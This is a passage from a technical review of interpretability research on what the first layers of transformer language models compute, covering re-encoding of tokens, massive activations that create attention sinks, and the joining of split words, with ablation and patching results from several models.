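Two occurrences of the same token therefore usually produce different outputs, which a table with one row per token can't reproduce exactly. A table covering every combination of token and position would need about 51 million rows and would still miss the effect of the preceding text on A.

The output could still be nearly constant for each token. Restricting GPT-2 small's position vectors to about 60 of the stream's 768 entries hardly changes the model's loss, and those entries carry little information about tokens. Position and token therefore interfere little before normalisation. Normalisation then makes each affect the other's scale, most of all at the first position, where an unusually large position vector shrinks the token's share of the normalised input.

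Some of the attention output may also depend mainly on the current token. Three of the 12 heads in layer 0 have weights that favour attention to earlier copies of the current token. When there are no earlier copies, these heads can attend to the current token instead, re-encoding it much as an MLP might. We can't determine from the equations how much of layer 0's output in GPT-2 varies with context, or how much the model's performance depends on that variation.

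### What tied embeddings may add

GPT-2's tied embeddings give layer 0 an additional job that Pythia's may not have. As *onóna* (2026) notes, each row of a tied table receives gradients, the signals that adjust weights during training, from both its input role and its output role. Suppose a tied model had no layers at all. Apart from the scaling in the final normalisation, its score for token v after token w would be

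score(v after w) = e_v · e_w

Swapping v and w leaves this product unchanged, so the model would give "the" after "of" the same score as "of" after "the". An accurate model of English would score these two pairs very differently. *Copy Suppression* suggests that MLP 0 may be important because of this kind of limitation, since a tied model without layers can't fully capture which tokens follow which.

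The raw embedding also tends to predict its own token. When GPT-2's embeddings pass straight to its output matrix, the input token nearly always gets the highest score. (In GPT-Neo, the shared offset gives the highest score to whichever token has the longest vector.) Repeating the current word is rarely a good prediction, so cancelling the raw embedding and representing the token in another way should help a tied model. This fits the result in *Copy Suppression* that subtracting the embedding just after MLP 0 slightly lowered the loss.

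Another result shows that the shared table is a compromise. In GPT-2 small, about 30 entries of the stream mainly carry position. Setting the token embeddings to zero in these entries while leaving the output matrix unchanged lowers the loss. Training could not find this improvement because tying forces the two matrices to change together. Token information in these entries probably interferes with position at the input but is useful at the output.

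Tying the input and output embeddings isn't necessary for the first-layer effect, which also occurs in the untied Pythia models. In a tied model, though, part of the damage from bypassing layer 0 could occur because the current token's embedding raises that token's own logit and layer 0 no longer corrects for it.

### Replacing a layer by its average for the current token

Token-conditional mean replacement would measure how far layer 0 acts as an extended embedding in models where the equations do not settle the matter. For each token w, take the average of a component's output over many occurrences of w in ordinary text. Then run the model and, at every position, replace the component's output with the average for the token there. In terms of the earlier split, f_0 = μ + t(w) + r, the replacement is

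c(w) = μ + t(w)

This removes only r, the variation with context and position. The remaining damage is the loss after this replacement minus the original loss.

For Pythia's MLP 0, the remaining damage must be zero because every output already equals its token's average. For the whole of Pythia's layer 0, any remaining damage must come from removing the variation in the attention output. In GPT-2, the damage could range from almost none to a complete collapse.

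Comparing token-conditional replacement with ordinary mean ablation shows how much the token-specific part contributes. Suppose, for illustration, that mean ablation of layer 0 raises the loss by 6 nats and token-conditional replacement raises it by 0.3. Restoring t(w) then removes 95% of the increase, so a table of fixed vectors can replace the layer almost completely. If token-conditional replacement raised the loss by 5 nats instead, the table would be a poor substitute.

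Small remaining damage is good evidence that the model can do without the contextual part of the component's output. It doesn't prove that the model never uses that part, because later attention layers may gather the same context. Large remaining damage is harder to interpret, because the model may need r, or later layers may handle the average vector badly. For a word such as "bank", an average over texts about rivers and texts about money may match neither meaning. A useful check is to substitute layer 0's output from another occurrence of the same token, which is a vector the model really produces, although it carries context from the wrong text.

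If a token occurs only once in the sample, its "average" is the layer's output in that text, including the effects of context, so testing on the same text would show no damage. The averages should therefore come from different texts from those used for the test, with a minimum number of occurrences per token. The result also depends on which parts of the layer are replaced, because replacing only MLP 0 leaves the attention output in the stream, and context still enters the model through layer 0.

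*Copy Suppression* reports a closely related test of token-only information. The study took text on which the layer 10 head was most useful and looked at the earlier tokens that the head attended to most. For each of these tokens, it kept only the part of the head's key input that pointed along the token's effective embedding. Attention to these tokens averaged 0.21 before the change and fell by a median of 0.09. The effective embedding therefore captures some of what the head uses, but far from all.

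The study then tested a richer token-only vector. It ran the model with every attention head limited to the current token and the marker at the start of the text, and recorded the stream just before the layer 10 head. With this vector in place of the effective embedding, the median change in attention was −0.06. Part of the shortfall therefore came from leaving out later layers' processing of the token on its own. The remaining drop suggests that the head also uses information from context. However, the experiment measures the attention of one head in layer 10, not how much GPT-2's predictions worsen when layer 0 loses its contextual part.

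## Attention sinks created by early layers

Besides re-encoding each token, an early layer can write a signal that is nearly the same for every text. In many models this signal is a massive activation, an extremely large value in one or two entries of the residual stream at the first position. Many later attention heads place most of their attention on that position, whatever token it holds, which makes it an attention sink. If layer 0 writes the signal or helps produce it, bypassing layer 0 can disturb attention throughout the rest of the model.

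### How one large value attracts attention

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an activation in the residual stream massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, the two largest activations average 2,557 and −1,507, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. Massive activations always occur in the same two of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

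An MLP usually writes these values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how this happens in Llama-2-7B. The MLP multiplies two linear functions of its input together, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. For the tokens that develop massive activations, the nonlinear function changes almost nothing, so the output is roughly quadratic. For an affected entry k and a normalised input x,

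output_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

Here s is a fixed vector of length 1 and λ_k is an unusually large number. Normalisation gives every x the same length, so the output depends on the angle between x and s. Raising the cosine of that angle from 0.1 to 0.8 multiplies the output by 64. The affected entries have nearly the same s, so they grow together and keep almost fixed ratios. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, also find a quadratic form, but they trace the trigger to a single entry of the MLP's input.

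The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weights are always 1 and each early attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns the first token's vector towards s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and line breaks are in a similar situation because they attend strongly to themselves in early layers.

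Normalisation then gives attention a vector with a nearly fixed direction, because the large values dominate it. In Llama-2-7B, the first position's vector has a norm of about 2,970. Before applying its learned scale, RMSNorm multiplies this vector by √4,096 / 2,970, or about 0.022. This reduces the two massive entries to about 55 and −32, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 to 0.004. The normalised vector therefore loses most of what distinguishes one first token from another.

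Each later head computes a key from this copy by multiplying it by a weight matrix. With w_a and w_b for the two columns of that matrix that act on the massive entries, the result is

key at the first position ≈ 55 w_a − 32 w_b

This vector is almost the same in every text, so training can adjust a head's queries to match it. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, ordinary keys tended to receive negative attention scores once the massive activations had appeared, while the keys of tokens with those activations received slightly positive scores.

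A modest advantage in score is enough to create a sink, because softmax is exponential and the weights must add up to 1. Suppose a head attends over 100 positions, and the first scores 6 points above the other 99, which all have equal scores. The first position receives

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 99) = 80%

of the attention, and the others share 20%. If the first key loses its advantage, every position receives 1%. The other positions together now receive 99%, so the head writes about five times as much of their content into the stream as before.

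Removing the sink can change the output of every head that relies on it. Such a head normally adds very little if the first position's value vector is small, or a nearly constant vector if it is larger. Once the sink is gone, the head adds a mixture of ordinary tokens' value vectors that later layers were not trained on. An ablation that changes only the first position can therefore cause damage at every position.

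### What happens when the signal is missing

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed the signal at its source in Llama 3 8B by setting the output of the layer 0 MLP to zero at the first position only. They left the embedding and the attention output in place. They then measured the sink rate, the share of heads whose average attention to the first position is at least 30%.

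The sink rate fell from 85–100% to zero. The first token's norm stayed within about twice that of the other tokens, rather than the usual hundreds to about a thousand times. A single MLP output at a single position therefore caused the sinks throughout the model.

That output carries no information about the text, because the first position in these tests always holds the same beginning-of-sequence marker, which can attend only to itself. At each layer, the marker's residual stream is therefore the same for every text, and so is the MLP output that the ablation removed.

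Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report no loss or perplexity for this ablation, so it shows that the layer 0 MLP creates the sinks but not how much removing them worsens predictions. The best evidence on predictions comes from experiments that change only the massive entries.

Sun, Chen and colleagues made the first such comparison, in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. At the layer where the massive activations first appear, they set them to zero or to their averages over 100 texts. Setting them to zero raised the 13B model's perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 4.88 to 5,729, and made the 7B model's perplexity infinite. Setting them to their averages left both perplexities unchanged to two decimal places. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations also did no harm. The models therefore depend heavily on the massive activations being present, but hardly at all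 on how their values vary between texts.

The harm from zeroing differs greatly between models, however. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on a wider range. These are some of their WikiText results with a beginning-of-sequence marker, with the increase in loss added:

| Model | Original perplexity | Perplexity with massive entries set to zero | Increase in loss (nats) |
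|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 2.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 0.1 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 0.02 |

Setting the entries to their means left every perplexity in the table unchanged to two decimal places. In GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, even setting them to zero changed perplexity by less than 1%.

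Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would fail, although the damage tended to be worse in models where the massive activation rises abruptly, stays level and then falls abruptly. One possible reason is that they zeroed the activation at only one layer. If several layers build it up, later layers can restore much of it. A small effect from zeroing therefore doesn't prove that the model could do without the activation.

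### Which layer writes the signal

Layer 0 writes the signal in Llama 3 8B, but in many models the signal first appears a few layers later. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) located the layer with the sudden jump in ten models and found sinks in the next layer. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) traced the largest rise in the first token's norm in GPT-2 Medium, from about 500 to 3,600, to attention in layer 3.

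In the table below, all layer numbers start at zero. Shi and colleagues appear to count from one, because their layer 7 in Qwen3-8B matches layer 6 in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*.

| Model | Where the signal arises | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Embedding | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | Layer 0 | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues |
| Pythia 410M | Layers 0 and 5–7 | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues |
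| Llama-2-7B | Layer 1 | *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* |
| Mistral-7B | Layer 1 | Shi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-13B | Layer 3 | *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* |
| GPT-2 Medium | Layer 3 (attention) | Baroni and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layers 3 and 4 | *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 5 | Shi and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 6 | *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* |

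The difference between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B is surprising because the two models share an architecture. The studies may have used different criteria, which could explain the difference because a norm that is already large after layer 0 can jump again later.

Layer 6 of Qwen3-8B writes the massive activation, which may explain why deleting that layer did unusually large damage. Removing the layer probably disrupts the sinks in the 29 layers that follow. But Garcia measured only about 0.55 nats of damage, far less than the damage from zeroing the massive entries in Llama-2-7B. A massive activation might also explain the layer 11 peak in SmolLM2-135M, whose cause the original study may not have tested.

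In GPT-2 Medium, however, Garcia's replacements between layer 3 and its neighbours had little effect, although the first token's norm rises most at layer 3. This result and the small effect of zeroing in GPT-2 make the massive activation an unlikely main cause of the first-layer collapse in that model.

The onset layer differs between the two Llama 2 models, and it may also be different in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. The fast early growth at GPT-2 XL's first position doesn't show which layer is responsible.

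Layer 0 could still matter in models where a later layer writes the signal. The later MLP produces massive values only if the first token's vector points along s, and the earlier layers help turn it in that direction. Bypassing layer 0 of Llama-2-7B could therefore prevent layer 1 from writing the signal. This follows from the proposed mechanism, but the zeroing experiments do not test it, because they remove the signal only after it has formed.

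### Whether a model needs massive activations

A trained model can depend on a massive activation even if a different model could work equally well without one. Baroni and colleagues removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 by replacing the standard deviation in each normalisation step with a fixed number, one step at a time, while fine-tuning the model.

In the resulting version of GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm stayed between about 300 and 500 instead of reaching 3,600. The sink rate fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. On held-out web text, the loss was 2.76, compared with 2.74 for a model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept normalisation. GPT-2 Medium can therefore learn to keep most of its sinks without an extreme norm at the first position.

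Fine-tuning included a penalty for differences in norm between positions, which would discourage a massive activation. However, Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in experiments without the penalty. They suggest that the model evens out the norms because normalisation no longer does so. Normalisation used to scale a very large vector down to the standard size, but without it such a vector would produce a very large input to the next layer.

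*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports similar results for models trained from scratch. The baseline was a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model trained on 100 billion tokens. One variant normalised the output of each attention layer and MLP as well as its input. Another replaced normalisation with DynamicTanh, a bounded function that acts on each entry separately.

| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
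|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Output normalisation added | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Both variants have far smaller activations and slightly lower perplexity than the baseline, and their sinks are about as common or more common. The study also removed the sinks by adding gates that let each head reduce its output according to the current stream. This had little effect on perplexity. The gates may replace one useful function of a sink, letting a head contribute almost nothing when it finds nothing relevant.

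Existing models are less flexible. Shi and colleagues masked part of the first token's input to attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, in the layers after the massive activation appears. Masking up to 70% of the entries, chosen by the size of their normalisation weights, did not lower the average score on five benchmarks. Masking every entry cut the average from 64.43 to 37.89. When they instead masked the few entries with the largest values, accuracy on PIQA fell from 80.30% to 49.24%, which is about chance on a test with two possible answers per question.

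Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that massive activations also keep a network's internal state away from points where a small change in the input would switch neurons on or off. In Pythia 160M, zeroing the six largest activations reduced accuracy from 41.21% to 21.09%, while zeroing six random ones reduced it only to 40.55%. With the largest six zeroed, the share of predictions that survived small, deliberately harmful changes to the token embeddings fell from 6.64% to 0.98%. This is weak evidence for the proposed function, because zeroing damages the model and could make it less stable for other reasons.

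### Separate and pooled means

Mean ablation can preserve this signal or almost erase it, depending on how one takes the mean. Taking a separate mean for each position keeps the massive activation at the first position. If that position always holds the same marker, its mean equals its normal output exactly, so the ablation changes nothing there. Resampling from the same position in another text has the same result.

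A mean pooled over all positions spreads the signal thinly across the text. Suppose a layer writes 2,557 into one entry at the first position and about zero into that entry at the other 1,023 positions. The pooled mean is

2,557 / 1,024 ≈ 2.5

The first position then loses 99.9% of its signal, and in Llama-2-7B every other position receives a value about twelve times the size of a typical entry. The ablation therefore removes the sink's source and adds a small disturbance at every other position. With longer texts, the disturbance is smaller, but the first position loses even more of its signal.

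Owen and colleagues calculated separate means for the first position and later positions because the massive values differ greatly in scale between the two groups. Replacing only the massive entries with these means preserved perplexity. The study did not compare them with a pooled mean, so the damage from pooling is a prediction based on the arithmetic and the zeroing results.

Pooling also affects the split f_0 = μ + t(w) + r. If a special marker always comes first and never appears elsewhere, its token-specific part t(w) contains the signal, so a token-conditional mean preserves it. If texts begin with ordinary words, the average for each word mostly reflects its later occurrences, and the first-position signal ends up in the remainder r. Removing r could then cause great damage that looks like a loss of contextual computation, even though the lost signal is nearly the same in every text.

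The attention sinks in Llama 3 8B depend on a constant of this kind, the layer 0 MLP's output for the beginning-of-sequence token. Replacing that calculation with a single stored vector would leave every prediction unchanged apart from rounding, but setting the vector to zero removes the sinks.

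## What early layers compute from context

Layer 0 can be indispensable even if it ignores the surrounding text, because it may re-encode the token or supply a constant signal. In the split f = μ + t(w) + r, only the remainder r varies with context. Most research on what early layers contribute to r concerns detokenization, which combines the pieces of a split word or phrase into one representation.

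A tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces, so "unhappiness" may become "un", "h" and "appiness". Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the model cannot combine all three pieces before the last one.

### Matched pairs of split words

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied words that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer normally keeps whole. They gave the model each word as its usual single token and also as two pieces, such as "ta" and "ble" for "table". The single-token run shows what the model should arrive at when it receives the pieces. Their measure of success, canonicity, compares the residual streams after layer 30, the second-to-last layer:

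canonicity = cosine between h_30 at the last piece and h_30 at the whole word

Canonicity predicts the model's behaviour well. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the most likely next token matched the one for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. For example, after "ad" + "vanced" the model predicted continuations that suit "advanced", but after "advance" + "d" it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet".

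Busigin and Pinter then built more than 12,000 pairs, each with one successful split and one failed split. In about half of them, the two words share their last piece. For example, "po" + "or" succeeds, with a canonicity of 0.91, and "err" + "or" fails, with 0.48. In the other half, the words share their first piece, as in "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51).

For each pair, they copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed run. They then measured how far the final representation moved towards that of the successful word. If a patch from "po" + "or" makes the run on "err" + "or" end up close to "poor", the copied vector must contain information that helps to form "poor". They report the result as

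gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

where each term is the similarity to the successful word's single-token representation.

| Piece that the two words share | Attention output of layer 1 | MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 53% | 28% at most, in layer 2 |
| First | 1% | 53%, in layer 1 |

Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer. When two words share their last piece, the embedding at that position is the same in both runs, so any difference must come from the first piece through attention. When they share their first piece, the two attention outputs are almost identical (average cosine 0.95), so replacing one with the other changes little. The difference then depends on how the MLP processes the last piece.

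Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention in layer 1 brings in information about a word's first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece. Three attention heads transfer most of this information, and patching all three at once closes 39% of the gap. Their outputs point only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word (average cosine 0.053), so the heads seem to supply part of the information needed to represent the word, not the complete representation.

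The patches also change predictions. Copying the layer 1 attention output raised agreement with the whole word's most likely next token from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for successful splits. Copying the same component's output from an unrelated word gave 3.9%, so the improvement depends on which word the output comes from.

As a control, the researchers used pairs of ordinary two-word phrases with the same last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". These phrases have no single-token version, so the researchers measured similarity to the final representation of the run that supplied the patch. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for phrases, compared with 50.8% for split words, so attention in layer 1 has about eight times as much influence when the two tokens form one word. Later layers may still bring in the first word of an ordinary phrase.

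Zeroing the layer 1 MLP's output at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP. The model's representations of the two different words in a pair have a similarity of about 0.43, so canonicity fell roughly a third of the way to that level. Zeroing an MLP after layer 3 had little effect.

The researchers also multiplied the MLP's output by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at zero to 0.95 at the normal strength, then declined. Scaling the output at the first piece had almost no effect, as one would expect if the pieces are combined at the last position.

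### Why detokenization does not explain a spike at layer 0

In Llama-2-7B, information starts moving between a word's pieces too late to explain damage that peaks at layer 0. When the words shared their last piece, patching any single component before layer 1 had no effect. Busigin and Pinter infer that the last piece has not yet received any information from the first. But the result rules out only transfers that change the final word representation, so layer 0 attention could still carry information with some other use.

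Yet zeroing the layer 0 MLP lowered canonicity about as much as zeroing the layer 1 MLP. If no useful information has moved between the pieces by that point, the layer 0 MLP must contribute something about the last piece alone, or something that does not depend on the word. The result fits the extended-embedding hypothesis, because the layer 1 MLP may need a re-encoded piece as input. The drop could also come from removing a constant part of the layer 0 MLP's output, or from a disturbance caused by the zeros.

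Layer 0 can thus be necessary for detokenization without doing any of the mixing. The effect of bypassing layer 1 would also be hard to interpret in this model, because that layer writes the massive activation at the first position. Busigin and Pinter's ablation at the last piece left that activation in place, but bypassing the whole layer would remove it along with the detokenization.

They found the same division of work between attention and MLPs in all twelve models they tested, but at different depths. The table shows results for eight of these models. In each case, they patched the whole residual stream at the last piece between inputs that differ only in the first piece.

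| Model | Position encoding | Gap closed after layer 1 | First layer to close 80%, two pieces | Same, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 82.8% | 1 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Rotary | 62.2% | 3 | 6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Rotary | 60.5% | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 51.9% | 2 | 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 51.0% | 5 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned vector | 15.7% | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned vector | 2.3% | 7 | 15 |
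| GPT-2 XL | Learned vector | 2.3% | 7 | 17 |

The models with rotary encoding finish most of the computation within a few layers, while those that add a learned position vector take longer. BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, falls in between. ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens. Busigin and Pinter suggest that rotary encoding and ALiBi let an attention head find the preceding token directly, whereas a model with learned position vectors must first work out which positions are adjacent. They have not tested this explanation.

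The mismatch with layer 0 is even clearer in GPT-2. GPT-2 models collapse without their first layer, yet in the two larger ones tested here, the stream after layer 1 barely determines which word the pieces form. Some information may already have moved between the pieces by then, since the patch could fail anyway if later attention layers bring in the failed word's first piece and override it. But the first two layers evidently do not settle which word the pieces form, so the collapse must have another cause.

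Longer words take more layers partly because the middle pieces pass information along. In Llama-2-7B, the stream closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. Replacing the streams at all middle pieces with those from the failed run lowered canonicity by at most 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The middle pieces were the same tokens in both runs, so this drop must come from information they had received from the first piece.

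### Words that the tokenizer really splits

That study tested only words that the model already knew as single tokens and that had been split artificially, so the mechanism might partly be a response to unusual input. Rare words and technical terms are normally split into several tokens, so they have no single-token vector to compare with.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama-2-7B combines the pieces of a word into a single representation. They took the residual stream vector at the word's last piece and inserted this single vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5–7, the model reproduced the whole word in 64% of cases. About 23% of the words could not be recovered from any layer, either because the model never forms a single representation of them or because this prompt cannot elicit it.

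They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish real multi-piece words from nonwords made by shuffling the pieces. The classifier's accuracy on the last piece's stream was close to chance in the first few layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. On the second-to-last piece's stream, it reached only 61%. The earlier piece is just as common in such words, so the model represents more than which pieces often occur together.

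The timing again points to the layers after layer 0. Kaplan and colleagues found that, in the layers they number 1 and 2, the last token of a multi-token word attends more to the preceding tokens than a single-token word does. In the layers that follow, it attends less. If they count from one, the increase includes layer 0. However, attention alone does not show what information is transferred, and their classifier detected little trace of a completed word that early.

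Kaplan and colleagues propose that the MLPs then retrieve the word from a kind of internal dictionary. For 85% of the words they examined, an MLP wrote an update associated with the whole word before the word became recoverable from the stream. Busigin and Pinter argue that their scaling test rules out retrieval of discrete entries, because canonicity changed smoothly as they scaled the MLP's output. The test is not well suited to that question, because scaling an MLP's output does not change how the MLP computed it. A vector from a lookup table could have an equally smooth effect when scaled.

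Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found another sign that early layers combine tokens. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, early layers lose information about the preceding tokens. The model keeps this information when processing single-token words. They used this loss to list sequences that a model may treat as units. The list includes "reticulum" and "thank you for your understanding", but also fragments of code and strings such as "5 Audi", so the loss is an imperfect sign of a meaningful unit.

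In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split text into single characters. This lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, by 3.5 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B and 35.8 for Llama-3.2-3B. They compared the residual streams with the embedding table and counted how many of the original tokens appeared among the five best matches at any position. At its best layer, Gemma recovered 96.8% of those tokens, and Llama 69.9%.

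When Yang and colleagues stopped characters within the same word from attending to one another in early layers, both recovery and accuracy fell substantially. This is good evidence that the models use early attention to rebuild words. But the recovery test blocked attention in the first five layers together, so it cannot show what layer 0 contributes. In another test, they subtracted the direction associated with each recovered word from a chosen layer onwards. Starting early did the most damage, but it also altered more layers, which could explain part of the difference.

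### What the first attention layer does in GPT-2

The first attention layer of GPT-2 does have weights suited to joining pieces. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) examined these weights in GPT-2 small without running the model. In one head, the attention score from position i to position j is, up to a constant factor and terms that do not affect the softmax,

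s_ij = (e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j)ᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) + b (e_j + p_j)ᵀ / σ_j

Here e is the token embedding, p is the position vector and σ is the scale used in normalisation. W and b come from the head's query and key weights together with the learned normalisation weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. One of them, e_i W e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j), depends only on the two tokens, except that position affects the scale, so it shows which tokens a head tends to connect.

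For the token "iens", this term in head 7 is largest for " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Kamoda and colleagues checked how well each head's term picks out token pairs that often occur together in real text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88 and head 1, which favours identical tokens, scored 0.40.

The position-only terms favour nearby tokens. One rises steadily towards the current position, and another oscillates but is also high nearby. On web text, head 7 favoured recent tokens, as predicted, while head 1 mostly attended to the current token.

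Head 7 therefore attends more to related tokens and to nearby tokens, and both tendencies would help to join pieces. This does not conflict with the late detokenization in GPT-2 Large and XL, because those are different models and attention weights show where a head takes information from, not whether later layers use it. Kamoda and colleagues also leave open how the model avoids joining neighbouring single-token words.

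Some heads in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, called duplicate-token heads, favour earlier copies of the current token. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) found that head 5 in this layer places 72% of its attention on the earlier copy when a random sequence repeats. On prompts such as the one about Mary and John, duplicate-token heads help mark the repeated name so that later heads can find the other name.

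Such a head uses context, but its output may vary less than its attention. At this stage, two copies of a token differ only in their position vectors, so much of the head's output will be the same whichever copy it attends to. The information that the token has occurred before must be in the remaining difference, or in how much attention the head shifts away from other tokens.

Adler and colleagues also tested how well average attention between tokens predicts each head's average output for each current token. Seven of the 12 heads in layer 0 were among the 15 most predictable of the model's 144 heads. This result describes the token-specific part t(w) and does not show that r is small, because a head that always attends to the preceding token also looks predictable after averaging over many contexts.

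### Truncating the context

A direct way to look for r is to keep the current token and change what comes before it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this in its *Fact Finding* series on how language models recall facts. It ran arbitrary prompts from the Pile in full, then cut each one down to its last few tokens. At each layer, the team compared the two residual streams at the final token:

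similarity = cosine between (h_full − m) and (h_short − m)

where m is the average stream over all tokens, which the team subtracted to remove any shared offset.

When only the five most recent tokens were kept, similarity was highest in early layers and fell gradually until about layer 10. Keeping only the current token and a beginning-of-sequence marker gave a much lower similarity, even just after layer 0. In the model tested, layer 0 therefore adds something that depends on nearby tokens, so a table with one vector per token could not reproduce its output exactly.

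Part of this difference could come from the truncation. Attention weights must add up to 1, so if only two positions remain, every head puts all its weight on them. A head that normally takes a broad average over the text would change its output even if no later layer used that average. The comparison also does not measure how much predictions depend on the change.

After layer 0, with ten tokens of context, similarity was extremely high for alphabetic tokens other than common words, including many word fragments. It was lower for common words and lower still for punctuation. Google DeepMind's team suggests that fragments need local processing first, while tokens with a clear meaning can take in more distant context straight away. Full stops may instead have low similarity because the first one in a text can become an attention sink. Removing earlier text may therefore turn an ordinary full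 stop into a sink and greatly change its residual stream.

### A position signal with a small effect

Some context-dependent computation in early layers concerns position. In GPT-2 small, Adler and colleagues found four heads in layer 1 and one in layer 2 where a token's position accounts for 90–99% of the variation in the head's output for a given token.

Three of these heads attend mostly to the beginning-of-sequence marker. The marker's value vector v is the same in every text, but the amount of attention a that it receives changes smoothly with the current position p:

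output ≈ a(p) · v + a smaller contribution from other tokens

The head can therefore encode position by varying how much of a fixed vector it adds. In one of the three, the model's position vectors explain 99.6% of the variation in a(p). The five heads write this signal mostly in directions that the original position vectors hardly use.

To test whether later layers need the signal, Adler and colleagues found 20 directions that contain most of it and removed those directions from the five heads' outputs. They left the original position vectors in the residual stream.

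| What the ablation removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| The 20 position directions, from the five heads | +0.0117 |
| The same directions, from layer 1 heads that do not write the signal | +0.0003 |
| 20 random directions | +0.0011 |

The increase of 0.0117 nats is about 38 times that of the first control and 11 times that of the second, but it raises perplexity by only about 1.2%. A component can therefore perform an identifiable computation and still have a very small ablation score.

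The controls are weaker than these ratios suggest, because they probably remove much less from the residual stream. 20 random directions out of 768 contain only about 2.6% of a typical vector's squared length, while the selected directions were chosen to contain most of the signal. The ablation may also remove a constant part of the heads' outputs that lies in the selected directions.

Removing the signal raised loss by 0.028 nats for tokens inside numbers and 0.016 for tokens that start a word, but by only 0.002 for punctuation. It lowered loss by 0.006 for tokens that continue a split word. It also changed attention, mainly in layer 2 and less in later layers. These results suggest that the heads help the model keep track of order, for example when it continues a sequence of numbers. They don't support the idea that the heads are involved in detokenization.

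### Why these experiments say more about computation

A layer's ablation score is a single number that lost context, lost token encoding, a missing constant or a harmful replacement could all produce. Patching between words that share their last piece excludes some of these causes by design. At that position, the two runs have the same token w, so a component's outputs are

successful run: μ + t(w) + r_s

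failed run: μ + t(w) + r_f

Copying the first output over the second changes the stream by r_s − r_f. The constant and the token-specific part cancel, so only information from context can produce the effect. The replacement is also a vector the model computes for that token, so the effect is less likely to come from an unnatural value.

These experiments also test predictions that could have failed. If layer 1 attention carries information about the first piece, patching it should matter when the first pieces differ and have almost no effect when they are the same. If a group of heads supplies a position signal, removing those heads should do the most harm on inputs where order matters. A high ablation score for layer 0 gives no comparable prediction about which information should move, where it should arrive or which inputs should be affected.

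The 53% patching effect in Llama-2-7B measures movement between two representations of split words, while a bypass score averages the damage over all tokens, including whole words that need no joining. The size of a patching effect is therefore not a share of the ablation score.

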